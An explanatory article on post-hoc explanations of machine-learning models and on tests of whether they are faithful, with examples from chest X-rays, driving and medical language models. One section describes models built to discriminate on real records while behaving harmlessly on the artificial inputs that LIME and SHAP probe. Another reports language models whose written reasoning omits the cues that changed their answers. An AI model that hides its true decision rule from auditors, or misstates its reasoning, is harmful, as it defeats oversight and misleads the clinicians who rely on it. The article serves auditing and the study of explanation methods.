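# Verifying the explanations and the behaviour of machine learning in aviation, driving and medicine

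## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it correct?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. The account comes from a separate procedure run after training, not directly from the model. Examples include a heat map laid over an X-ray and a short list of the symptoms that counted towards a diagnosis. Such explanations matter most where a person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, as in medicine, driving and aviation.

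In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, so anyone with the code can in principle find the line that caused a result. For a learned model, programmers write only a general formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The code of a network that finds tumours may be almost identical to the code of one that sorts photographs of dogs. The networks differ in their weights, which a person cannot read as reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even that network has 941 weights. A printout of them would describe the model perfectly, but a student could not learn from it why their predicted grade was low. Leading networks of the time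 already had more than ten million weights.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) say in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a complex model needs a simpler one that approximates it. The approximation can be wrong, so an explanation of this kind has to be checked for correctness. Using only models simple enough to inspect avoids the problem. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer this where it is feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build such a version of many modern models, including language models.

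### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a widely used method called LIME. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with pieces left out, runs the model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves on records close to this patient's and may be badly wrong for another patient.

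SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model's average output is a 10% risk of heart disease, and its output for one patient with high blood pressure and high glucose is 40%. If the blood pressure comes in first, the expected output rises from 10% to 20%, and the glucose then takes it to 40%. In the other order, glucose takes it to 25% and blood pressure adds the remaining 15 points. SHAP averages over the orders, so blood pressure gets 12.5 points and glucose 17.5, and with the starting 10 these add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind has that property together with two other reasonable ones. The proof concerns how to share out a number. It does not settle which question about the model the number ought to answer, and LIME and SHAP can give different scores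 for one prediction even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions, as Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?*

For images, the scores usually take the form of a saliency map, a heat map over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. The method weights each grid by how much a chosen label's score would rise if the values in that grid rose. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the picture. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

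A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* applies the idea to a network that scores women's risk of diabetes from eight measurements. For one woman, the explanation is that her score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. The method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, x the real input and y′ the target output. The first term moves the output towards y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The result depends heavily on how d measures closeness. In the paper's law-student example, an ordinary squared distance produced students whose race had the value 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contain only 0 and 1 for race. A counterfactual is also partial by design, so one that leaves age unchanged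 is not evidence that age played no part.

Explanation by similar cases shows the physician earlier patients who resemble the current one. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes systems that search a database for the images most similar to a given scan. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) observes that this suits clinicians, who often recall typical cases when making a judgement. If the search is separate from the classifier, the two may measure similarity differently, and the retrieved patients may have little to do with the classifier's output. Some designs avoid this by making the comparison part of the model. In *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), the network compares patches of a new mammogram with learned prototypes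 and predicts from the similarity scores, so the explanation is no longer post-hoc. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs to be verified. They cite attention weights, which researchers had accepted as explanations of language models until tests cast doubt on them.

Language models can also provide explanations through stated reasoning, the steps a model writes out while reaching its answer or to support it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a model that produces the right answer to 2x + 5 = 15 along with a tidy derivation. The derivation is convincing because the model has learned from human text what a derivation looks like, but it could look the same even if those steps didn't produce the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes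 a practical criterion under which stated reasoning is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can be good in at least three senses. It is faithful if it describes what actually determined the output (some authors call this "fidelity"). It is plausible if it seems reasonable to someone who knows the subject. It is useful if a person makes better decisions with it than without it. None of these properties implies another.

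A hypothetical classifier flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital that supplied the training images used a portable machine for its sickest patients, and that machine prints a marker in the corner of each image. The classifier has learned to rely on the marker and ignore the lungs. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for it. The classifier is still right most of the time at that hospital.

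If the software displayed a heat map with a single bright spot on the marker, the map would be faithful but not plausible, because a radiologist would find it absurd. It would also be of little help with the current patient. The spot looks the same on every flagged scan, whether the flag is right or wrong, so the radiologist still has to read the image unaided.

Now suppose the map instead comes from a procedure that shades any cloudy area in the lower lungs, whatever the classifier did. The map looks as a radiologist would expect, but it is false. On scans where the classifier is wrong, it is worse than no map, because it gives a plausible reason for the wrong answer. Kshirsagar makes the general point in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may reassure a clinician while concealing a shortcut.

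An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the classifier or resembling medical reasoning. Suppose software scatters specks at random over a chest image, including the shoulders and background, and a separate error detector makes them denser when the classifier is probably wrong. The specks don't show why the classifier produced its output, but a radiologist who has learned that dense specks signal a likely error will make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a similar case for text, in which the heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it, though the highlighted words had no role in the output. Better performance by users is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

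Experts also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. They need the explanation because they do not know how the model reached its output, so they judge whether it agrees with their own knowledge. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) draws the same conclusion for clinical imaging and also rules out using expert-drawn tumour outlines to measure faithfulness. Experiments support this distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), training methods that made an image model's explanations more plausible improved their faithfulness less consistently, and one method that made the model more resistant to shortcuts lowered its faithfulness score.

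A faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong, and is sometimes useful for that reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment was small and had no comparison group, and answering the same questions twice may itself have made the students reconsider. The shortcut was also easy to recognise once highlighted.

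*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for explanations in medical devices, applied in this order: consistency under small changes to the input, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Only explanations that pass the earlier, less demanding checks go on to studies with physicians. The paper gives the example of a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. A map highlighting the background would score low on plausibility and high on fidelity. Because plausibility is checked first, the proposed order would discard the one map that reveals the flaw. The order is reasonable for comparing explanation methods on a model already known to be sound, but risky when the model may be flawed.

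Faithfulness has more than one meaning. It can mean that the highlighted features are enough to produce the output, or that the model no longer produces the output without them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Anyone using the faithfulness tests described in the next section therefore has to state what they take the explanation to assert.

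### What a proof adds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, it can prove that changing the brightness of a given X-ray by up to 2% will never alter the output. This is a stronger guarantee about behaviour than testing can give, because testing only samples the possible changes, but it does not explain why the model produces that output. The pneumonia classifier that responds to the corner marker might easily pass the brightness check, because the marker stays legible. It would fail a check that altering the corner of the image never changes the output, which would expose the shortcut, but someone would have to suspect the corner before choosing that property to check.

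### Who oversees the system, and who else needs an explanation

How useful an explanation is depends on who receives it and when. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary widely with the situation.

| Overseer | What the person oversees | Rough time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Advice on a scan, diagnosis or treatment | Minutes for a routine reading, days for many treatment choices, seconds to minutes in an emergency |
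| Safety driver | An automated car, from inside it | A second or a few seconds |
| Remote operator | One or more driverless cars, over a data link | Seconds while a car is moving, minutes once it has stopped and requested help |
| Pilot | Automated flight, navigation and alerting functions | Seconds near the ground or in a collision alert, minutes or more in cruise |
| Air traffic controller | Predicted conflicts between aircraft and proposed instructions | Up to a minute or two for an urgent alert, perhaps 20 minutes for planning |

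At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a safety driver who stops to study a heat map has in effect decided to let the car continue. Advice on a scan, by contrast, has no effect until the physician acts on it. Some explanations also used to be slow to compute. In 2016 LIME needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, whereas Grad-CAM needed little more than a single run of the network. Faster computers reduce that delay but not the time a person needs to read the explanation. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which participants took on average 140% longer when they saw a detailed graph-based explanation, while ordinary heat maps added no time.

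Even with time to spare, users may want something other than technical accuracy. Participants from a care setting in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found algorithmically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples tied to their work. Whether users also need faithfulness depends on what they use the explanation for. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that users may not need it when they only want to know whether to rely on a particular output, a purpose the random specks could serve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that clinicians do need it when they want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, because an unfaithful explanation would lead them to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

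Engineers ask about causes so that they can change the model or its data. The bright spot on the corner marker, nearly worthless to the radiologist, is very valuable to them. They also have time to compare thousands of explanations, whereas a physician sees one. Certifiers decide before a system enters service whether it is safe enough in all the conditions it will meet. An explanation of one output helps them very little with that, and a later section covers what they accept instead. Accident investigators study a single event after it has happened. *The State of Post-Hoc Local XAI Techniques for Image Processing* (Leong, Keoh and Li, 2024) lists such investigations among the main uses of explanation in safety-critical systems, as a way to trace a fault to the component where it began. Investigators have months and may be able to rerun the model on recorded inputs. A plausible but false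 explanation is especially harmful to their work, because it can lead them to close an inquiry while the fault remains in every other vehicle of the type.

Researchers evaluate the faithfulness of explanations more often than they test explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% reported evaluating faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These counts are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. When asked about their difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

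## How can an explanation be tested against the model it describes?

Researchers have to test explanations indirectly, because they don't know the true reasons for a network's output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if people knew what mattered to the model, they would not need to estimate it. In an indirect test, a researcher changes the model, the input or the training data in a way that should either change the explanation or leave it the same, then checks whether the explanation behaves as expected.

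### Randomising the model

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change a great deal if a researcher overwrites them with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, overwrote the weights layer by layer, from the output towards the input, and at each stage compared the new saliency map of a picture with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

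The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The plain gradient scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. Guided Backprop, a variant that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a model.

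Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline picture to the real one, gave a mixed result. After randomisation a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The method therefore fails the test if one compares only the size of the scores, but passes if one keeps their signs. The result can also depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although its top tenth of image patches overlapped with the original's barely more than by chance.

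A method can also fail the randomisation test because of the images used. Adebayo and colleagues used, among others, small images of one handwritten digit on a black background. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that an untrained network may also respond to the digit, since the image contains nothing else. Even a faithful map could then highlight the digit both before and after randomisation. They built a harder task by pairing photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the object from one of two groups. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, and so passed. Their evidence is mostly example maps compared by eye, but it is enough to show that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another.

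A bad explanation can also pass the randomisation test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why they do well. The paper also argues that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, so the lake should stay blank in both maps. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of pictures to see which ones the network needed, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

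Randomisation therefore works best as a screen for methods that ignore the model altogether. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, and it is necessary only with the right task and similarity measure. Readers also need a control to tell whether a correlation between maps is high or low. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomised models, then compares the five with each other as a control. The trained model's maps always resembled the randomised models' maps less than those maps resembled each other.

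### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion tests change the input rather than the model. The researcher ranks the pixels by their scores, greys out or blurs the highest-ranked ones a few at a time, and records the output. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall faster than when the researcher removes the same number of pixels at random. An insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and the output should rise quickly if the ranking is faithful.

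The result of a deletion test depends on whether the tester deletes features one at a time or together. Here, deleting a feature means setting it to a baseline of 0. For example, a model might output the larger of its two inputs, max(x₁, x₂). If the input is (1, 1), the output is 1. Deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
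| How far does the output fall if this feature alone goes to 0? | 0 | 0 |
| How far does the output rise if this feature alone is added to the baseline (0, 0)? | 1 | 1 |
| What is the feature's Shapley value? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting either feature alone doesn't change the output, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Deleting both lowers the output to 0. For the Shapley value, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. All the scores in the table are correct, but they measure different things. A score of 0 means the model doesn't need the feature when it has the other one, 1 means the feature is enough by itself, and 0.5 is a fair share of the total. (A later section covers a logical objection to Shapley values.) The Shapley values would therefore fail a test that deletes one feature at a time, even though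 they are correct for what they measure.

Medical data often contain redundant features. Two blood tests may measure nearly the same thing, and a model's output may stay the same when either one is deleted but change when both are. An unchanged output after deleting one feature is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

The usual objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square over the corner of an X-ray changes the classifier's output, the classifier may have relied on the marker in that corner, or the output may have changed because no training image contained a grey square. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a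 constant value. A new network trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still held enough information to classify most of them, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy must have come from their being unlike its training data.

Two methods partly address this problem. One is to use a less disruptive replacement, as Binder and colleagues did when they filled the covered patches from a blurred copy of the same picture. The other is to compare deletions guided by each ranking with random deletions of the same size, so that the damage affects both results. Neither method removes the problem, because a compact patch and a scatter of pixels may be unlike the network's training images in different ways.

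### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues tested explanations by retraining the model. They replaced the pixels that the explanation scored highest with the average colour in every training and test picture. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measured its accuracy, repeating the training five times. Because the new network has seen the filled-in patches throughout its training, a fall in accuracy should mean that the replacement removed useful information.

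They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that wrongly put the least informative features first. When they deleted features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had deleted three quarters of the features and started on the informative ones. On three large image collections, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than picking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

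*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes, however, that retraining tests which variables matter to the model's accuracy, not which ones mattered to a particular prediction. It also evaluates a different network from the one that produced the explanation. The hypothetical pneumonia classifier relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray, so a faithful map highlights the marker. Suppose that the lungs predict the disease nearly as well. If a researcher deletes the marker from every image and retrains, the new network learns to use the lungs and loses little accuracy, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, and they delete different fractions of the pixels, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once the last of those features is gone.

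A map can also get a better score without containing any more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing maps without using the model or the picture, and this improved the retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be that blurring turns scattered dots into blobs, and deleting blobs from a bird photograph removes whole heads and wings. On a collection of such photographs, deleting scattered random pixels covering half of each picture left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

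Song and colleagues also give a small artificial case in which each input has two random bits and the label is always a copy of the first. An informative set of maps points to the first bit for some models and the second for others. A fixed map that always points to the first bit explains none of the models, because it is the same for all of them. It still gets the best possible score, because a network retrained with that bit deleted does no better than chance. The procedure rewards maps for finding whatever predicts the label, which may not be what the model uses.

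### Planting a known shortcut

A researcher can also test an explanation method on a model built to rely on a known feature. To test a heat-map method for X-rays, they could stamp a small symbol on every pneumonia image in the training set and on none of the healthy ones, then train a classifier. Before looking at any maps, they should stamp some healthy test images and check that the classifier now labels them pneumonia, because it may not have learned to use the stamp. They then check whether the maps highlight the stamp. As a control, they can train a second classifier on images where the stamp appears at random. A good method should not highlight the stamp for that classifier.

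In a similar test, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Each network was right on 99% of test images. Because both were trained on the same kind of picture, any difference between their maps had to come from what they had learned. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

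Failing this test is strong evidence against an explanation method, since a method that misses a shortcut the researcher planted can hardly be relied on to find an unknown one. A method that passes may still miss other kinds of shortcut. A heat map is well suited to showing a stamp, which is small, sharp and in one place, but if a classifier relied on the overall brightness of a portable machine's images, there would be no single spot to highlight.

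*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, found 119 papers proposing some version of comparing an explanation with a known answer, more than for any other approach. In some of these papers the known answer is an outline that a person drew around the object, so the tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness. The review adds that a map which always highlights the centre of the picture can do well on these tests, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject there.

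### Small changes to the input

Stability tests are based on the idea that similar cases with similar outputs should get similar explanations. The researcher adds a little noise to a scan, checks that the model's output has barely changed, and measures how much the explanation has changed.

Bove and colleagues separate several possible causes of a large change in an explanation. LIME and similar methods draw random samples, so they can give two different explanations of the same input. Running the method twice on the unaltered scan shows how much of the change comes from this sampling. The model's behaviour may also change abruptly near this input even though its output stays level, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Smoothing the explanation would hide this behaviour, which a certifier, among others, would want to know about.

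A stable explanation may still be false. An edge detector is very stable, and a map that is the same for every patient is perfectly stable. Stability matters to a physician who would be puzzled by different explanations for two nearly identical scans, but it is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

In a related test with a clearer result, the researcher changes the model without changing its behaviour, for instance by adding a constant to every pixel and adjusting the first layer to cancel it. The explanation should then stay the same. The preprint of the review *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) treats any change in the explanation as unwanted sensitivity, since the model's behaviour cannot be the cause.

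### Altering stated reasoning

A language model's written steps need different tests because they do not come with a score for each feature. A researcher can alter the input or the steps.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, writes out its reasoning and recommends against a scan. A researcher then adds a line to the notes saying that a senior colleague favours a scan. If the model now recommends one but its reasoning discusses only the symptoms, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this approach. In one experiment, the correct option came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt. The models' answers shifted towards the first option, and their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researcher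 has to run each version many times before attributing a change to the added line. The test also covers only the influence the researcher thought to add, so reasoning that mentions the senior colleague may still leave out something else.

The other approach alters the steps. The researcher cuts the reasoning short, or changes a correct step into a wrong one ("the patient's oxygen level is normal"), and has the model finish from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step, though the model may also have corrected the error without writing that down. If the answer changes, the step does influence it, but the text may still be incomplete, because the model may have used considerations it never wrote down. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made such changes and found that dependence on the written steps varied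 greatly between tasks. The objection to deletion also applies here, since a model may react oddly to a sentence it would never have written itself.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite both papers as good examples of how to put a claim about faithfulness in a form that an experiment could refute, but say neither paper is evidence that stated reasoning is generally faithful. They also note that researchers in this area use several incompatible notions of faithfulness. There are few established tests. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups and found only two that researchers had applied directly to explanations in natural language, though they think another 15 could be adapted.

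### Models built to fool the explanation

All these tests depend on nobody having tried to cheat. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) turned the objection to deletion into a method of attack. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificially altered copies of the input, many of which look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminates by race on records that look real but switches to a harmless rule on records that look artificial. Because LIME and SHAP gather most of their evidence from the artificial records, their explanations mostly describe the harmless rule.

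Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, survey more than 70 publications on the security of explanations. Some attacks alter the input so that the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't. On a CT scan, for example, an attacker could shift the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis, and a radiologist might then take a biopsy from the wrong place. Other attacks retrain the model to give the same predictions with different explanations.

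Most of these attacks require knowledge of the model's weights and of the explanation method. This limits the risk to a hospital from outsiders, but a developer has all of that knowledge and may have a reason to make a product look sound. Even an explanation method that works well on ordinary models can mislead when the model itself has been manipulated. An auditor who suspects manipulation can keep the choice of explanation method secret, or change real records in realistic ways so that the model is less likely to detect the test.

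### What the scores cannot settle

A correctly computed score for an honest model can still mislead. A physician who sees a positive SHAP value for glucose may take it to mean that lowering the patient's glucose would lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that nobody can safely draw such conclusions from a method that is both complete and linear. "Complete" means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of inputs:

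Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the score of feature j, x is the patient's record and X is a record drawn from the baseline. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. Suppose it predicts risk from glucose alone, and its prediction is 40% for this patient and 10% on average. Completeness fixes the glucose score at 30 percentage points, whether the predicted risk rises or falls with glucose around the patient's level.

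The theorem extends this to models with many features. When one feature moves a short distance, a model's output might respond in different ways, such as rising or falling. If someone has to tell models with any two such responses apart using only that feature's score, their rates of correct answers on the two kinds of model add up to no more than 1 in the worst case, which a coin toss also achieves.

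The result assumes that the feature has room to vary and that part of the baseline lies outside the short range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the patient and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changes it further away, where the baseline lies, to give the score any chosen value. Linear models are too simple for this, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable when SHAP may not be.

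Because training might never produce such contrived models, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing when used to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables of data. No method clearly beat guessing on images, though the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few users want to know about a single pixel.

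In the same experiments, the researchers found the right answers by making 20 copies of each input, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recording the model's outputs. A user with access to the model can do this too, without an attribution method. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier relies on the corner marker can add the marker to some images, remove it from others and compare the results. However, someone has to think of the marker first. Testing features one at a time would also miss the inputs' effect in the max example, where lowering either input alone does nothing, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every feature added.

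*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a complementary result for strongly correlated features. If two blood tests carry almost the same information and a model is trained twice, one version may rely mainly on the first test and the other on the second, with equal accuracy. No ranking of features by importance can then match each model, stay the same across both, and order every pair. Ranking the two tests as tied gives up the complete order, which seems a small loss for a physician, who would otherwise see the ranking flip after a routine software update.

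### Too many measures, or too few definitions?

Dembinsky and colleagues drew their 41 groups of measures from 362 papers. Eighteen of the groups are aimed directly at faithfulness, and few of the 41 have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones. They recommend using several complementary measures and comparing each score with that of a random explanation. They did not test the measures against each other, so their review doesn't show which ones agree in practice.

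Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers in the field have been inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for. They also argue that no single test captures all of faithfulness, so a method can pass some tests and fail others. Of the conference papers they counted, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. The 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed named 16 techniques for feature attribution alone. When asked why they had picked a method, 53% cited ease of use or documentation, and 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

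Moshkovitz and colleagues also respond to the objection that practical work brings quicker benefits than theory, and that definitions will emerge from it, as theory followed practice in deep learning. They reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably more accurate, whereas explanation research has no such measure of progress. This reply is persuasive for broad claims that a method "explains the model", but weaker for narrow ones. Adebayo and colleagues did not need an agreed definition of an explanation to show that some maps barely depended on the network, and a hospital does not need one to find out whether a marker changes the output.

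## What have such tests found in medical and driving models?

Researchers have applied these tests to chest X-ray classifiers, to driving models that write out a reason before choosing a path, and to language models that answer medical questions. Many of the explanations failed, though some were still useful to developers looking for a fault they already suspected.

### Heat maps on chest X-rays

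Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. Radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in one collection and drawn boxes around areas of pneumonia in the other. The team checked whether each method's maps located the abnormality, whether the maps changed when the team randomized the network's weights, and whether they stayed similar when the team retrained the network or used a different design. All eight methods failed at least one check.

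The score for how well a map located the abnormality reaches 1 when the brightest pixels are exactly the ones the radiologists marked. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to draw the outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw the boxes scored 0.596. Five methods failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images, but only two failed it on the pneumonia images. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that a method can pass the test on one task and fail it on another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a method that passed on someone else's images will pass on its own.

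A score of 0.224 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two radiologists would agree. Saporta and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then marked the same images independently, and the match between their marks and the reference became the human benchmark. The team compared seven saliency methods with it in two ways. One was the overlap between two regions A and B, defined as the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

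IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The other measure was whether the map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. For the human benchmark, the radiologists picked the point they thought most representative of the finding.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Part of this gap comes from its coarse grid, which cannot trace a small outline even if the network responds to the right spot. The overlap measure also penalizes small regions more for the same error. Shifting a square sideways by 5 pixels gives an overlap with the original of 0.78 if the square is 40 pixels wide, but only 0.33 if it is 10 pixels wide. The same measure applied to the radiologists, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Grad-CAM also located findings better when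 the network was more confident, so its maps tended to be worst on the uncertain cases, where a physician would most want help.

Saliency maps can also be compared with where radiologists look. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one of its measures, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. The same method can therefore match outlines of disease poorly but eye movements well, because radiologists also look at healthy parts of the image.

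Both comparisons test plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map will overlap poorly with the outlined air pocket, and a map that does not depend on the network could overlap well. The randomisation failures are the only results above that give direct evidence about faithfulness. The overlap scores do show that physicians should not use these maps to locate lesions, a task for which a network trained to draw outlines is better.

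### Shortcuts that developers suspected, and shortcuts they did not

Explanations did much better in an audit of COVID-19 classifiers. In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays, usually taking the positive images from one source and the negatives from another. Anything that differed between the sources, such as the lettering on the films, then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained classifiers this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and found that they were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

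The team used explanations to find out what had caused the drop. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the patient's left or right side, as well as the lungs. The team also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, then examined what it had changed. This can reveal differences that are hard to see on a saliency map, such as a change in overall brightness. Finally, they edited suspect features in real images and confirmed that the classifier's output changed. This last step matters most because it would have revealed whether a saliency map was misleading.

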